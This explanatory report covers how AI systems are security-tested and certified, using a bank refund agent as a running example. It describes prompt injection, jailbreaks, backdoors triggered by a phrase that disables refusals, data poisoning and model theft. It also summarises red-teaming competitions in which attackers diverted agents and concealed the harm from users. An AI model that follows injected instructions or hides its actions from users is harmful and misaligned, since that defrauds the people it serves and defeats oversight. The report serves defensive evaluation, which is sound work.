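# Testing and certifying AI systems for security: facilities, validation data, standards and national programmes

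## What does it mean to test and certify an AI system for security?

AI security means protecting an AI system, its data and its model from people who try to manipulate, steal or disable it. In a security test, people or programs attack the system under controlled conditions and record how often they succeed. In certification, an independent body examines the test results and formally states that the system meets a set of written requirements. Certifiers have done this for ordinary IT products for decades, chiefly under an international scheme called the Common Criteria, but certifying AI systems is still new.

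The model is the trained core of an AI system, a large file of numbers (the weights) that turns an input into an output. The system also includes the software around the model, the databases it can access and the permissions it has. An agent is a system that can act through tools, for instance by browsing, running code or sending messages.

### Security, safety and the ability to attack

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a voluntary set of requirements, treats AI security as a subset of cyber security. The government wrote a separate code because AI has weaknesses that other software lacks. An earlier UK government review, *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), written by the accountancy firm Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University, distinguishes these from ordinary weaknesses by asking whether a weakness would persist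 without the AI. A stolen administrator's password would still be a problem without the model, but a sentence in an email that a model mistakes for an instruction would not.

Attackers can target either the AI model or the conventional systems around it, so a tester has to examine both. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers only attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, and leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to conventional cyber security. A laboratory that tested only for the attacks in this taxonomy would miss a weakness such as an unlocked server. The taxonomy also explains why the AI side depends so heavily on testing. Cryptographers can often prove that an algorithm is secure under stated conditions, but no such proofs exist for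 the machine-learning algorithms in wide use, and developers adopt most defences because they appear to work.

AI safety is a different and wider subject than AI security. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives aligning AI with human values as an example of safety, and protecting AI from external threats such as cyberattacks as an example of security. A chatbot that gives a wrong drug dose has a security problem if somebody tampered with its data, but a safety problem, or simply a quality problem, if it invented the dose unprompted.

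A cyber capability evaluation measures how well a model can attack other systems. The result is no guide to how well the model itself resists attack, which is what a security test measures. For example, a model that is expert at finding software flaws may still follow instructions in an email from a stranger.

Official names blur these distinctions. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government's announcement, explained the new name by citing the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, which means security against people who misuse AI. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 has "security" in its title, and the Congressional Research Service reads it as part of a turn towards protecting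 AI from outside threats. Yet the order's classified benchmarking process sorts models by their cyber capabilities, meaning what they could do to other people's computers. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the home page of the US government's testing centre, lists guidelines for securing AI systems alongside evaluations of dangerous capabilities and searches for backdoors in foreign models as parts of the centre's mission.

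NIST draws these distinctions more clearly in a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which was open for comment until January 2026. The draft has separate headings for securing AI systems, using AI to defend networks, and thwarting attacks that use AI. Only the first is AI security in the sense used here.

### Seven classes of attack

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goal, the stage at which the attacker intervenes, and how much the attacker knows and controls. The goal may be to put the system out of service, corrupt its output, get at private information, or make it do what its owner forbids.

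The oldest concern in the field is misleading inputs, called evasion. The attacker alters the input, often too slightly for a person to notice, and the system produces the wrong output. In a well-known case, researchers altered stop signs so that a vision system classified them as speed limit signs.

An attacker who poisons training data intervenes much earlier. Publishers of large datasets sometimes distribute only a list of web addresses, and developers download the pages themselves. An attacker who buys some of the listed domains can replace their pages, and a coding assistant trained on the replacements might learn to recommend insecure code. The UK government's code requires developers to document where public training data came from, because they will probably discover any poisoning only after training, if at all.

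A backdoor is hidden behaviour that somebody plants in a model during training or supply and that a chosen trigger sets off. For example, a particular phrase might switch off the model's refusals, and the model would seem normal until it received that phrase. Buyers cannot count on their own later training to remove a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors survived both further training for a new purpose and additional safety training.

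Prompt injection exploits a design flaw. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on through the same channel, so it can treat text in a document as a command. In one demonstrated attack, a hostile email causes an email assistant to forward its owner's messages to the attacker, without the owner doing anything except receiving the email.

The person who bypasses an AI system's safeguards is usually its user. In such an attack, called a "jailbreak", the user might use role-play to get an answthat the developer trained the model to refuse. Jailbreaks are a concern for both security and safety, because they defeat a defence and the harm falls on third parties.

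Models also leak private data. When given the opening words of a text from its training data, a model sometimes reproduces the rest, including telephone numbers. Vassilev and colleagues report studies in which certain models revealed email addresses at rates above 8%. In another study, for certain combinations of model and dataset, a small fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of developers' confidential instructions for their applications.

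An attacker can steal a model by breaking in and copying the file of weights. An attacker can also do it without breaking in, by querying a commercial service many times and using the answers to build a model that behaves much like the original. Attackers often want the copy so that they can practise attacks on it in private.

### From requirement to certificate: a bank's refund agent

Suppose a bank wants a customer service agent that reads incoming email, looks up the customer's account and can issue refunds. The bank buys the language model from a developer and builds the rest itself. Several of the attacks above apply, but the obvious worry is prompt injection, where a fraudster hides an instruction to the agent in a complaint and the agent follows it and issues a refund.

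The bank wants to show its regulator that this will not happen. The general term for this is conformity assessment. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary published by the two main international standards bodies, defines it as demonstrating that an object meets specified requirements, and defines a requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated".

It is hard to state a security requirement in a form that can be tested. Under the UK government's code, developers and operators must design AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks. A laboratory could not pass or fail an agent on that requirement, because it specifies no particular attack and no limit. Another provision is that an AI system should hold only the permissions on other systems that its function requires. This is easier to check, because an assessor can list the agent's permissions and ask what each one is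 for. A testable requirement for the bank might be that an attacker who knows the agent's defences, and can only send it email, must not succeed in more than a stated share of attempts to obtain a refund that the bank's rules forbid.

The bank, its regulator or a scheme owner (the organisation that maintains the rules for a family of assessments) then has to choose the share. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend any tolerable level of risk, because it depends on the use.

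Testers next need a test method, a procedure that two laboratories could follow and get comparable results. The usual measure is the attack success rate. If testers send 400 hostile emails and 12 of them produce a forbidden refund (the numbers are invented), the rate is 12/400, or 3%. But a fraudster can write more than once, and if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 emails is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, about 95%. The method should therefore fix the number of attempts, and the requirement should also cap the loss from a single success.

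The attacks testers choose also affect the result. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, give the example of a banking chatbot. Attacks unrelated to banking can produce a misleading rate, and comparing two different applications by the rate alone may mislead further. They add that the rate describes one session and may differ in another, so testers should repeat the run and report the results together.

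The laboratory carries out the method and produces a measurement. To test the refund agent, it must supply people who are good at attacking agents and a copy of the bank environment, with a mailbox, plausible customers and a payment system that moves no money. The British code requires developers to test what they release but only recommends that they use independent testers.

A certifier reviews the measurement and whether the testing was adequate, then decides whether the agent meets the requirement. If it does, the certifier issues a certificate. An agent's certificate needs a narrow scope, limited to a specific version of the model with specific instructions, tools and refund limit. If the developer later replaces the model, the certificate no longer covers the agent the bank is running. ISO/IEC provide for this with surveillance, the systematic repetition of assessment to keep a certificate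 valid, and with suspension and withdrawal when the requirements are no longer met. New attacks also make these measures necessary, even if the bank changes nothing.

An accreditor attests that the laboratory and the certifier are competent, impartial and consistent in specific activities. The limit to specific activities matters because a laboratory with long experience of testing payment terminals may have nobody who can write a convincing prompt injection. The accreditor therefore needs assessors who can recognise that gap.

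The bank's board, its regulator and perhaps an insurer rely on the result. Many buyers have little else to go on. The British review of 2024 drew on interviews with five of one firm's clients, in insurance, banking and media. It found that some organisations were unaware of their AI risks, while others knew of them but lacked the expertise to assess them. Such a small sample is weak evidence about the market, but certificates serve buyers like the second group. In ISO/IEC's terms, however, a certificate is not in itself a legal guarantee.

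Independence depends on the assessor's relationship to the object being assessed. A first party provides the object, a second party has a user's interest in it, and a third party has neither role. Only a third party's statement counts as certification. The bank is a second party when it tests the model it is buying, and a first party when it vouches for the agent it offers to customers. If it hires a consultant to vouch for the agent and controls the work, the assessment is still first-party.

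### Model, application, organisation or person

To understand a claim that something is "certified", a reader needs to know what the certificate covers. *What is certification?* (2021), from IAF, the former international association of accreditors, lists products, processes, systems and persons as things that can be certified. Four kinds of object matter for AI security.

| Object | What an assessor examines | What stays open about the refund agent |
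|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained model as its developer supplies it, for example how often it follows injected instructions | The effect of the bank's own instructions, tools and permissions |
| Finished application | The whole agent in realistic surroundings, with its limits and controls | Its behaviour after the next change, and under attacks outside the test |
| Organisation's management | Whether the bank has procedures for risk, access and incidents, and follows them | Whether a given hostile email works |
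| Person's skills | What a tester or engineer knows and can do | The quality of what that person goes on to build or test |

A weakness in a model can carry over into every product built on it, and Vassilev and colleagues note that the application adds vulnerabilities of its own. The same model might be harmless in an agent that drafts replies for a clerk but costly in one that issues refunds unsupervised.

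Management certificates are the most familiar kind. IAF associates certification mainly with standards for quality and environmental management, and there is also a standard for information security management. A bank can legitimately hold a management certificate even if nobody has ever tested its AI agent by attacking it.

### Facilities, data and standards

To certify the refund agent properly, a laboratory would need a facility for attacking it, with computers, simulated customers and payments, access to the model, and enough isolation that a successful attack harms nobody. Ordinary office equipment is not enough if the simulation must seem real to the agent, or if the model's developer requires the weights to be protected.

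The laboratory would also need validation data, meaning the emails, attacks, environments and correct answers it uses for testing. The emails have to resemble the bank's real correspondence without exposing real customers. The attacks have to be current, and the developer must not have trained the system on them.

Finally, certification would need a standard, so that a pass in one laboratory means the same as a pass in another. Researchers have not reached that point. Vassilev and colleagues complain that results on defences routinely cannot be compared, because different papers start from different assumptions and use different methods. The US government was still collecting ideas for agents when MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported that CAISSI, then called CAISI, had asked industry how it measures and improves agent security.

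## Why can existing product security certification not simply be applied to AI?

The Common Criteria is the natural candidate for certifying an AI agent. It already has written requirements, test methods, laboratories and national bodies that review the laboratories' work. More than thirty countries recognise its certificates, according to *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a former evaluator's review of how evaluations go wrong.

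A vendor could submit a product containing a language model for certification today, but evaluators rely on four assumptions: that the vendor can specify how the product behaves, that repeating a test gives the same result, that the vendor can find and patch a flaw, and that the product stays the same after evaluation. These assumptions hold imperfectly for ordinary software and much less well for language models. The software around the model is easier to evaluate than the model itself.

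### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

The vendor first draws a boundary around the "target of evaluation". Everything outside it is the operational environment, which the evaluator largely takes on trust. For the bank's refund agent, the boundary might include the language model, the bank's instructions to it, the program that feeds it emails and the rules that limit refunds, but leave out the payment system. Patel describes vendors who draw the boundary too broadly and then cannot produce evidence about components that other companies built. A bank that buys its model would have this problem because it knows little about how the developer trained it.

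The vendor then writes a security target, a document that states the product's intended use, the threats it faces and the security requirements it claims to meet. The laboratory evaluates the product only against this document, so a vendor could make the evaluation easy by claiming little. Protection profiles limit this by setting the requirements for a category of products, such as payment terminals. In the United States, a product must match its profile's requirements exactly.

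Next, evaluators set the product up by following the vendor's instructions, test whether it meets the claims in the security target, and search for weaknesses. A certification body reviews their report and issues the certificate. According to Patel, the process usually takes months to years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. The certificate covers one version in one configuration, and it does not mean that the product is free of vulnerabilities.

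The Common Criteria divides the search for weaknesses into five levels, AVA_VAN 1 to 5. Its methodology for evaluators, *CEM:2022* (2022), ties each level to the strength of attacker the product must resist. For the EUCC, the EU's version of the scheme, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) groups the levels into two grades of assurance, "substantial" and "high".

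| AVA_VAN level | Attacker the product must resist | How the evaluator searches | EUCC grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic | Checks publicly known weaknesses | Substantial |
| 2 | Basic | Also considers generic weaknesses, without a fixed structure | Substantial |
| 3 | Enhanced-Basic | Focuses on parts of the design that raise concern | High |
| 4 | Moderate | Works through all the design evidence to a plan | High |
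| 5 | High | Works through all the design evidence to a plan | High |

At levels 1 and 2, evaluators need only the knowledge they could pick up from security bulletins and mailing lists. They are expected to search conference papers and university theses only from level 3, which matters for AI because academic researchers have often been the first to demonstrate an attack. A level 2 assessment also would not consider attacks requiring Moderate or higher potential, according to *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, guidance from FMV, the Swedish defence agency that runs Sweden's scheme.

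EUCC certificates last up to five years, or longer if the national authority agrees. Vendors may not assess their own products. Levels 4 and 5 are open mainly to products for which the EU has approved a specific evaluation method, such as smart cards. The lists in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), which amended the scheme, cover passports, SIM cards, tachographs and payment terminals, among other things, but no AI product. The vendor of an AI agent could still write its own security target and apply at levels 1 to 3. For level 4 or 5, a national authority would have to accept that the case was exceptional and approve an evaluation method.

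### Scoring a prompt injection

When evaluators find a weakness, they have to decide whether an attacker of the relevant strength could exploit it. Under the methodology, they score the attack on the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity and equipment it requires. The sum of these scores is the "attack potential" the attack requires.

Suppose a tester spends most of a week finding an email that makes the refund agent pay out a forbidden refund. She is "proficient", meaning that she is familiar with the security behaviour of this type of product but lacks an expert's command of the underlying techniques. She uses public information, an ordinary computer and an email account, and she can write to the agent whenever she likes. Version 3.1 of the methodology, the edition before *CEM:2022*, gives these points:

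| Factor | The tester's attack | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | More than a day, up to a week | 1 |
| Expertise | Proficient | 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access | 0 |
| Equipment | Standard | 0 |
| **Total** | | **4** |

In that edition, any total from 0 to 9 means that a Basic attacker could carry out the attack. Even levels 1 and 2 require resistance to a Basic attacker, so the agent could not meet any assurance level, or obtain even a "substantial" certificate, until somebody dealt with the weakness.

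If an expert had needed between two weeks and a month to find the email, the attack would score 4 for time and 6 for expertise. The total of 10 is the lowest score at which an attack requires an Enhanced-Basic attacker. The agent could then pass at level 2, with the flaw recorded as a "residual" vulnerability (a known weakness that the assumed attacker cannot exploit), but it would still fail at level 3. However, a prompt injection is text, so if the expert publishes it, a beginner can copy it the same day. The score would then fall towards zero even though the agent had not changed.

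Evaluators should not put too much weight on the exact numbers. The Common Criteria methodology describes its point values as "not mathematically proven" and allows evaluators to adjust them to the technology. The EUCC has special guidance on scoring attacks against smart cards and secure hardware, but none for AI. Two laboratories might reasonably disagree on whether a program that generates thousands of hostile emails counts as standard or specialised equipment, a difference of 4 points in version 3.1.

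The agent can also pass in two ways without any improvement in the model. The vendor can leave prompt injection out of the security target, so the laboratory has no claim about it to test. Or the vendor can rely on a countermeasure in the operational environment, such as a clerk who approves every refund, because the methodology lets evaluators treat an attack as infeasible if such a countermeasure blocks it. That may be a good defence, but the certificate then applies only to banks that keep this check in place.

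### Specifying what a model does

In an ordinary evaluation, the vendor describes each of the product's interfaces and the evaluator checks that the product behaves as described. In Patel's example, a security target lists twelve combinations of encryption methods, but the evaluator finds that the device offers only nine. The mismatch is easy to see because the list is finite.

An agent that reads email accepts any text, which makes it hard to test. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) discuss this difficulty in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a report on a July 2022 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and Stanford's Cyber Policy Center. They write that AI vulnerabilities generally come from a complex interaction between the training data and the training algorithm. Many are hard to predict before the model is trained,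 and testers cannot easily cover the range of possible inputs afterwards.

It can even be unclear what counts as a vulnerability. Musser and colleagues use the example of a person whose sunglasses make them harder for a facial recognition system to recognise. The person might be trying to evade the system, or might be wearing sunglasses because it is sunny. The bank faces the same difficulty with a customer who wins an undeserved refund by telling the agent a sad story. Unless the security target says which kinds of persuasion the agent must resist, the evaluator cannot tell whether the agent has failed.

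Some standard search techniques do not carry over to AI either. The methodology's suggested way to find a backdoor in ordinary software is to run the documented functions, note which parts of the program never run, and read those parts. A backdoor in a neural network is spread through the same weights that perform the network's legitimate functions, so an evaluator cannot isolate it this way.

The vendor can still set precise limits on what the agent is able to do. For example, it can specify that the agent cannot refund more than €100 and can pay only into the account that made the purchase. Ordinary software can enforce these limits whatever the model produces. For the model itself, the vendor can instead specify a maximum attack success rate, which is weaker than a full description of behaviour.

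### Repeating a result

The certification methodology requires the vendor's test plans to contain enough detail for someone else to reproduce each test. But a language model's output is usually partly random, so the same hostile email may fail in one run and succeed in another. Passing a test once is therefore weak evidence that the system will resist that attack.

The Common Criteria already deals with chance, so this obstacle is smaller than it appears. A password is a probabilistic defence, since any guess might be right. Evaluators are supposed to assume the worst case, such as a user who chooses a poor password, and to confirm for themselves how many guesses an attacker can make in a minute. They could treat prompt injection similarly, by running enough trials to measure reliably how often attacks succeed and checking how many emails the bank lets one person send.

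The scheme also does not require two evaluators to search for weaknesses in the same way. Under the methodology, the steps of a less structured analysis can vary, as long as the evaluator documents them and another evaluator could reach the same conclusion about the level of assurance. In this respect, existing practice with human attackers is a reasonable model for AI red teaming.

A harder problem is that a test may not show why a system behaved as it did. Patel notes that when a device rejects a wrong password over an encrypted connection, the recording shows that the connection closed but not why. The evidence for a correct refusal is therefore weaker than for a successful login. The gap is wider with an AI agent. If the agent ignores a hostile email, its defence may have worked, or the model may have misread the email in a way that the attacker could fix with a small change of wording.

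### Flaws that nobody can patch

Ordinarily, a vulnerability is reported, its harm is assessed, and a patch removes it. The EUCC builds on this process by requiring certificate holders to give outsiders a way to report vulnerabilities. The holder must analyse the impact of each one and tell the certification body if it probably affects the product's conformity. The holder then proposes a remedy, and the certification body reviews the certificate.

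One of the main questions at the CSET and Stanford workshop was whether AI vulnerabilities fit this process. Musser and colleagues say that "patching" a model may require expensive retraining, or may not be feasible at all. Retraining can also make the model worse at its normal tasks. They expect organisations to mitigate such flaws more often than remove them, and to keep systems online with known vulnerabilities.

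They nevertheless recommend extending existing cybersecurity processes to AI, and they do not regard the vulnerabilities of deep learning as different in kind from others. They define a vulnerability broadly enough to include AI, as any conditions or behaviours that allow somebody to violate a security policy. Participants also saw no need at that time to amend anti-hacking laws for attacks on AI. This is the considered opinion of specialists rather than the result of a trial, and they formed it when most known attacks on AI had taken place in research settings.

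Their position is convincing for most of the process. A bank can receive a report about a prompt injection, reproduce it, estimate the losses and warn other users, as it would for any other flaw. The process fails when the flaw has to be repaired. Under the European Commission's 2024 regulation, the certification body must withdraw a certificate if a vulnerability is not residual and the holder cannot remedy it, so an agent loses its certificate if the holder cannot stop a Basic attacker from injecting instructions.

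The remedy can be outside the model, though. If the bank limits refunds, requires approval for unusual ones, and removes the agent's access to accounts it does not need, the injection may still work on the model but cause nothing that the security target forbids. The certificate would then depend on those controls.

### Evaluating everything except the model

The Common Criteria are still useful for AI, mainly because most of an AI system is ordinary software, which laboratories know how to evaluate. They can test whether a stranger can log in to the agent's control panel, whether the connection to the payment system is properly encrypted, and whether the server that holds the weights is running unnecessary services. They can also test the refund limit by sending a request for €10,000 directly to the payment software, bypassing the model.

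A cautious evaluator could go further by assuming that the attacker already controls all of the model's output, then assessing how much damage the rest of the system permits. This avoids nearly all the difficulties of specifying and testing a model, and it would give the board useful information about the bank's maximum loss.

If the vendor leaves the model outside the certified boundary, the certificate does not show how well the agent resists fraud. The payment software can refuse to pay €10,000, but it cannot tell an honest €60 claim from a fraudulent one, because the bank bought the model to make that judgement. Patel warns that vendors can leave an evaluation with little to test by delegating one security function after another to the environment, even when each delegation is reasonable. The EUCC requires the certificate or its accompanying report to state whether the certification covers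 the whole product or only parts of it, but this helps only buyers who read that statement.

If the developer hosts the model and the bank reaches it over the internet, the developer's computers are probably part of the environment. An EUCC certificate for the bank's agent would not show that those computers are secure, so the bank would need other evidence.

Cryptography is a precedent for assessing a difficult component separately. Common Criteria evaluators do not look for weaknesses in encryption algorithms themselves. In the US scheme, a separate NIST programme validates that a product implements each algorithm correctly, and the evaluator relies on the result. A scheme for AI could similarly rely on a separate assessment of the model. But that assessment would have the same specification problem, because an encryption algorithm's output can be compared with the one correct answer, while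 most of the emails a model will receive have no single correct response.

### What a model update does to a certificate

An EUCC certificate holder undertakes to sell only products that are "strictly identical" to the certified one. If the model is inside the boundary and the vendor replaces its weights, the product is no longer identical. The same applies to fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, perhaps to teach it the bank's refund policy. The agent may look the same to customers, but earlier attack results may no longer hold. Musser and colleagues note that when organisations deploy locally fine-tuned versions of a central model, attacks and defences do not necessarily transfer between versions. Pascu (2025), in *AI and Cybersecurity*, a presentation from the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists retraining and continuous learning among the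 challenges for certifying AI.

The Common Criteria covers changes to certified products under rules called assurance continuity. The certificate holder sends the certification body an analysis of each change, and the body decides whether it is minor or major. Since the European Commission's amendment of December 2025, the EUCC has defined a major change as one that "may adversely impact" the assurance in the certificate. For a minor change, the certification body adds a maintenance report and the certificate remains valid. A major change requires re-evaluation, but the laboratory can reuse earlier results that still apply.

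The rules do not mention AI models, but their general terms suggest how a certification body would treat changes to the refund agent:

| Change | Probable treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correction to the wording of the manual | Minor | The regulation gives editorial changes as an example |
| New or fine-tuned weights, with the model inside the boundary | Major | Resistance to attack may have fallen, and the vendor cannot tell from the change alone |
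| Retraining to close an exploitable prompt injection | Major | The regulation gives fixes for exploitable vulnerabilities as an example |
| New weights, with the model outside the boundary | Minor if the certified controls work whatever the model does | A change in the environment can still be major if it may weaken the certified product |
| No change to the agent, but a new kind of attack | Re-assessment | The threat has changed |

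Re-assessment, in the last row, may suit AI best. The laboratory that did the original evaluation repeats the parts that new threats might affect, chiefly the search for weaknesses. If the product fails, the certification body withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope. A scheme for AI agents could require re-assessment at short intervals instead of waiting until the certificate nears expiry.

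The EUCC also allows a vendor to have its patching procedure evaluated along with the product. If a confirmed vulnerability has critical effects, the vendor can then release a patch immediately, as long as it submits the patch to the laboratory within five working days. The bank could use this to install a retrained model during an attack. For routine updates, the procedure covers minor changes that the parties have defined in advance. A certification body might agree, for example, that an update is minor if the new model does as well as the old one on a fixed set of attacks, but fraudsters would also use attacks outside that set.

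Full re-evaluation is safer but may be too slow. The laboratory could reuse the simulated bank, the test plans and the results for unchanged software, but it would have to attack the new model from scratch. If this took six months and the developer replaced the model every four, the bank would never run a certified version. The bank could stay on an older, certified model if the developer agreed to keep it available, but it would miss any security improvements in newer versions.

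## What can a security test of an AI system show?

A successful attack proves that a system has a weakness, but a failed one proves much less, because the same attack might succeed if worded differently. Testers therefore make many attempts and estimate how often a given kind of attack succeeds, much as a factory samples its output to estimate the share of faulty parts. Their estimate is less reliable than the factory's, because attackers can find out what the testers tried and do something else.

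Testers can reuse a fixed set of known attacks, have a program search for new ones, or pay people to invent them. They can aim these attacks at the model alone or at a whole agent in a simulated workplace. For some simple models, an alternative to testing is a mathematical proof that no attack below a certain size can succeed.

### What 300 clean trials are worth

Suppose a laboratory sends the bank's refund agent 300 hostile emails and none of them works. The measured attack success rate is 0%, but the true rate, p, could be higher. If the attempts are independent, the chance of n failed attacks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper limit for p at the value that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 failed attacks, the laboratory can claim with 95% confidence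 that the true rate is no higher than about 1%.

Even if each attempt has only a 1% chance of success, a fraudster who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
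| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

If the bank wanted to hold that fraudster's chance to 5%, the laboratory would need about 5,800 clean trials. A program can send that many emails, but a team of human experts probably cannot write them. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has released optstop, a tool that saves some of the effort by stopping a test where the estimate is precise enough and continuing where the result is still uncertain.

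The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the laboratory sent 30 different emails ten times each, and each email tends to work every time or fail every time, the 300 trials provide little more information than 30 would. The bound is then closer to 10% than 1%.

The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the test. The laboratory drew its 300 emails from some pool, perhaps a published collection or the ideas of three employees, and the 1% is an estimate for that pool. It does not cover a new kind of email that a fraudster thinks of. In the extreme case of a backdoor, where a particular phrase makes the agent pay any refund, 30,000 clean trials without that phrase give no information about the backdoor.

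### Known attacks and new ones

A fixed set of attacks takes few resources to run and is easy to repeat. Testers can run the same attacks before and after an update to check whether it has reopened an old weakness. The set measures resistance only to attacks that somebody has already written down.

In January 2025 the US government's testing centre, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later that year, measured how much this leaves out. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes CAISI's tests of an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. "Hijacking" here means prompt injection through material that the agent reads, such as the hostile email to the bank. The testers used AgentDojo, a free test suite from ETH Zurich that simulates an office, a travel service, a Slack workspace and a bank. In each scenario, the agent has a legitimate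 task and encounters data designed to divert it to a harmful one.

This model had ranked among the best on AgentDojo at resisting hijacking, and the strongest existing attack succeeded only 11% of the time. The centre's staff and red teamers from UK AISI then wrote attacks for this model, developing them on some of the office tasks and testing them on others they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker might not need detailed knowledge of the agent's environment.

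The agent was the same throughout, so a laboratory that had used only the existing attacks would have reported a figure about seven times too low. The test covered one model, which newer ones have long since replaced, and the gap may be smaller for others. But defences that pass fixed tests often fail adaptive ones, in which the attacker designs the attack knowing how the defence works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences, most of them with success rates above 90%, although the developers of most had reported rates near zero.

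### Programs that search for attacks

An automated search proposes an attack, scores the system's response and revises the attack, often thousands of times. Some search programs need access to the model's internal numbers, while others need only its replies. Srivastava and colleagues describe ASTRAL, a testing system that generated its own test inputs and exposed substantially more unsafe behaviour than fixed test suites did.

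An automated search for attacks measures what an attacker could achieve with a particular program and amount of computing. A failed search is hard to interpret, because the system may be strong or the program may be weak. This was less of a concern with image classifiers because, according to Nasr and colleagues, simple algorithms that need little computing break defences for those models more reliably than any person could. With language models, the programs are slow, need a lot of computing and are difficult to tune, and human experts routinely do better. One well-known algorithm sends the target model 256,000 queries to optimise a string of about 20 tokens (words or parts of words).

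A laboratory can check its attack program by running it against a version of the agent without the defence. If the program fails there too, its failure against the defended agent is little evidence that the defence works. The test report should also state how much computing power the program was allowed, since a real attacker may have more.

An attack's measured success rate depends on the number of tries as well as the method. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods in which the newer method scored 89% and the older one 31%. For each harmful request, the newer method generated 392 responses and in effect counted a success if any of them was harmful, while the older method generated only one response. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful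 response in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%, so the newer method could have scored higher without being any better.

One study tested the effect of repetition alone by putting 160 requests from another study to the model Llama 2 7B 50 times each, without disguise and with the randomness of its output turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreaking methods in the original study had scored 88% on that model, and most had scored below 60%. The two studies used different graders, so the 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable. Still, a laboratory that reports the result of a sophisticated search should also report the result of repeating the undisguised requests.

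### What human attackers find

People can invent attacks that no program has learned to look for, and competitions get many of them to try. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on agents built on 13 models, for prizes totalling $40,000. The security company Gray Swan ran it with UK AISI, CAISI and several AI developers. In each of the 41 scenarios, attackers controlled one item that the agent would read, such as an email, a file or a web page. They usually had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply to its user.

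Participants beat every model at least once, but the models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate per attempt and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest:

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Successes as a share of attempts | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios with at least one success, out of 37 | 13 | 37 |
| Success rate when the organisers reran attacks that had beaten any of the models | 2.5% | 45% |

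Participants found successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 scenarios, about a third of the total, though a buyer who saw only the 0.5% might think the model almost immune. Those 13 scenarios would matter more to a fraudster who needs only one email to work.

The rate also depends on what the organisers counted as an attempt. Participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response and decide whether to submit it for judging. They submitted about 68,000 of the 272,000 attempts. Of those submissions, 8,648 succeeded, which is 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

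Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message, because participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A real attacker would have to find this out. The participants' extra information supports this reading, but the argument leaves out differences in skill. A few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results, yet the average also includes beginners' attempts, and a bank has more reason to fear skilled attackers. One family of near-identical attacks, all from the same person, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Successes also kept accumulating at a roughly steady pace, which suggests that participants would have found more if the competition had gone on longer.

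After the competition, the organisers tried the attacks that had beaten each model on the other models. The 44 attacks in their sample that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. If a fixed set of attacks is drawn from the failures of weak models, its success rate against a strong model can therefore be close to 0% even when that model has weaknesses that a good attacker would find. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* therefore recommends competitions particularly for models that already resist the known attacks.

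An earlier exercise by UK AISI and Gray Swan, held in March and April 2025, found 62,000 vulnerabilities. This count shows that attackers can succeed often, but without the number of attempts, it does not measure how well any particular agent resists attack.

Human red teaming is expensive, and a laboratory cannot repeat it exactly, because the same people come back with more experience and different people bring different ideas. In certification, two competent laboratories could therefore attack the same agent and report quite different success rates.

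### The whole agent at work

A test of the model alone shows whether it follows a hostile instruction, but a bank needs to know whether money leaves the account. In a simulated workplace, testers can check the payment record instead of interpreting what the agent wrote, and they can see whether controls such as a refund limit stopped the attack.

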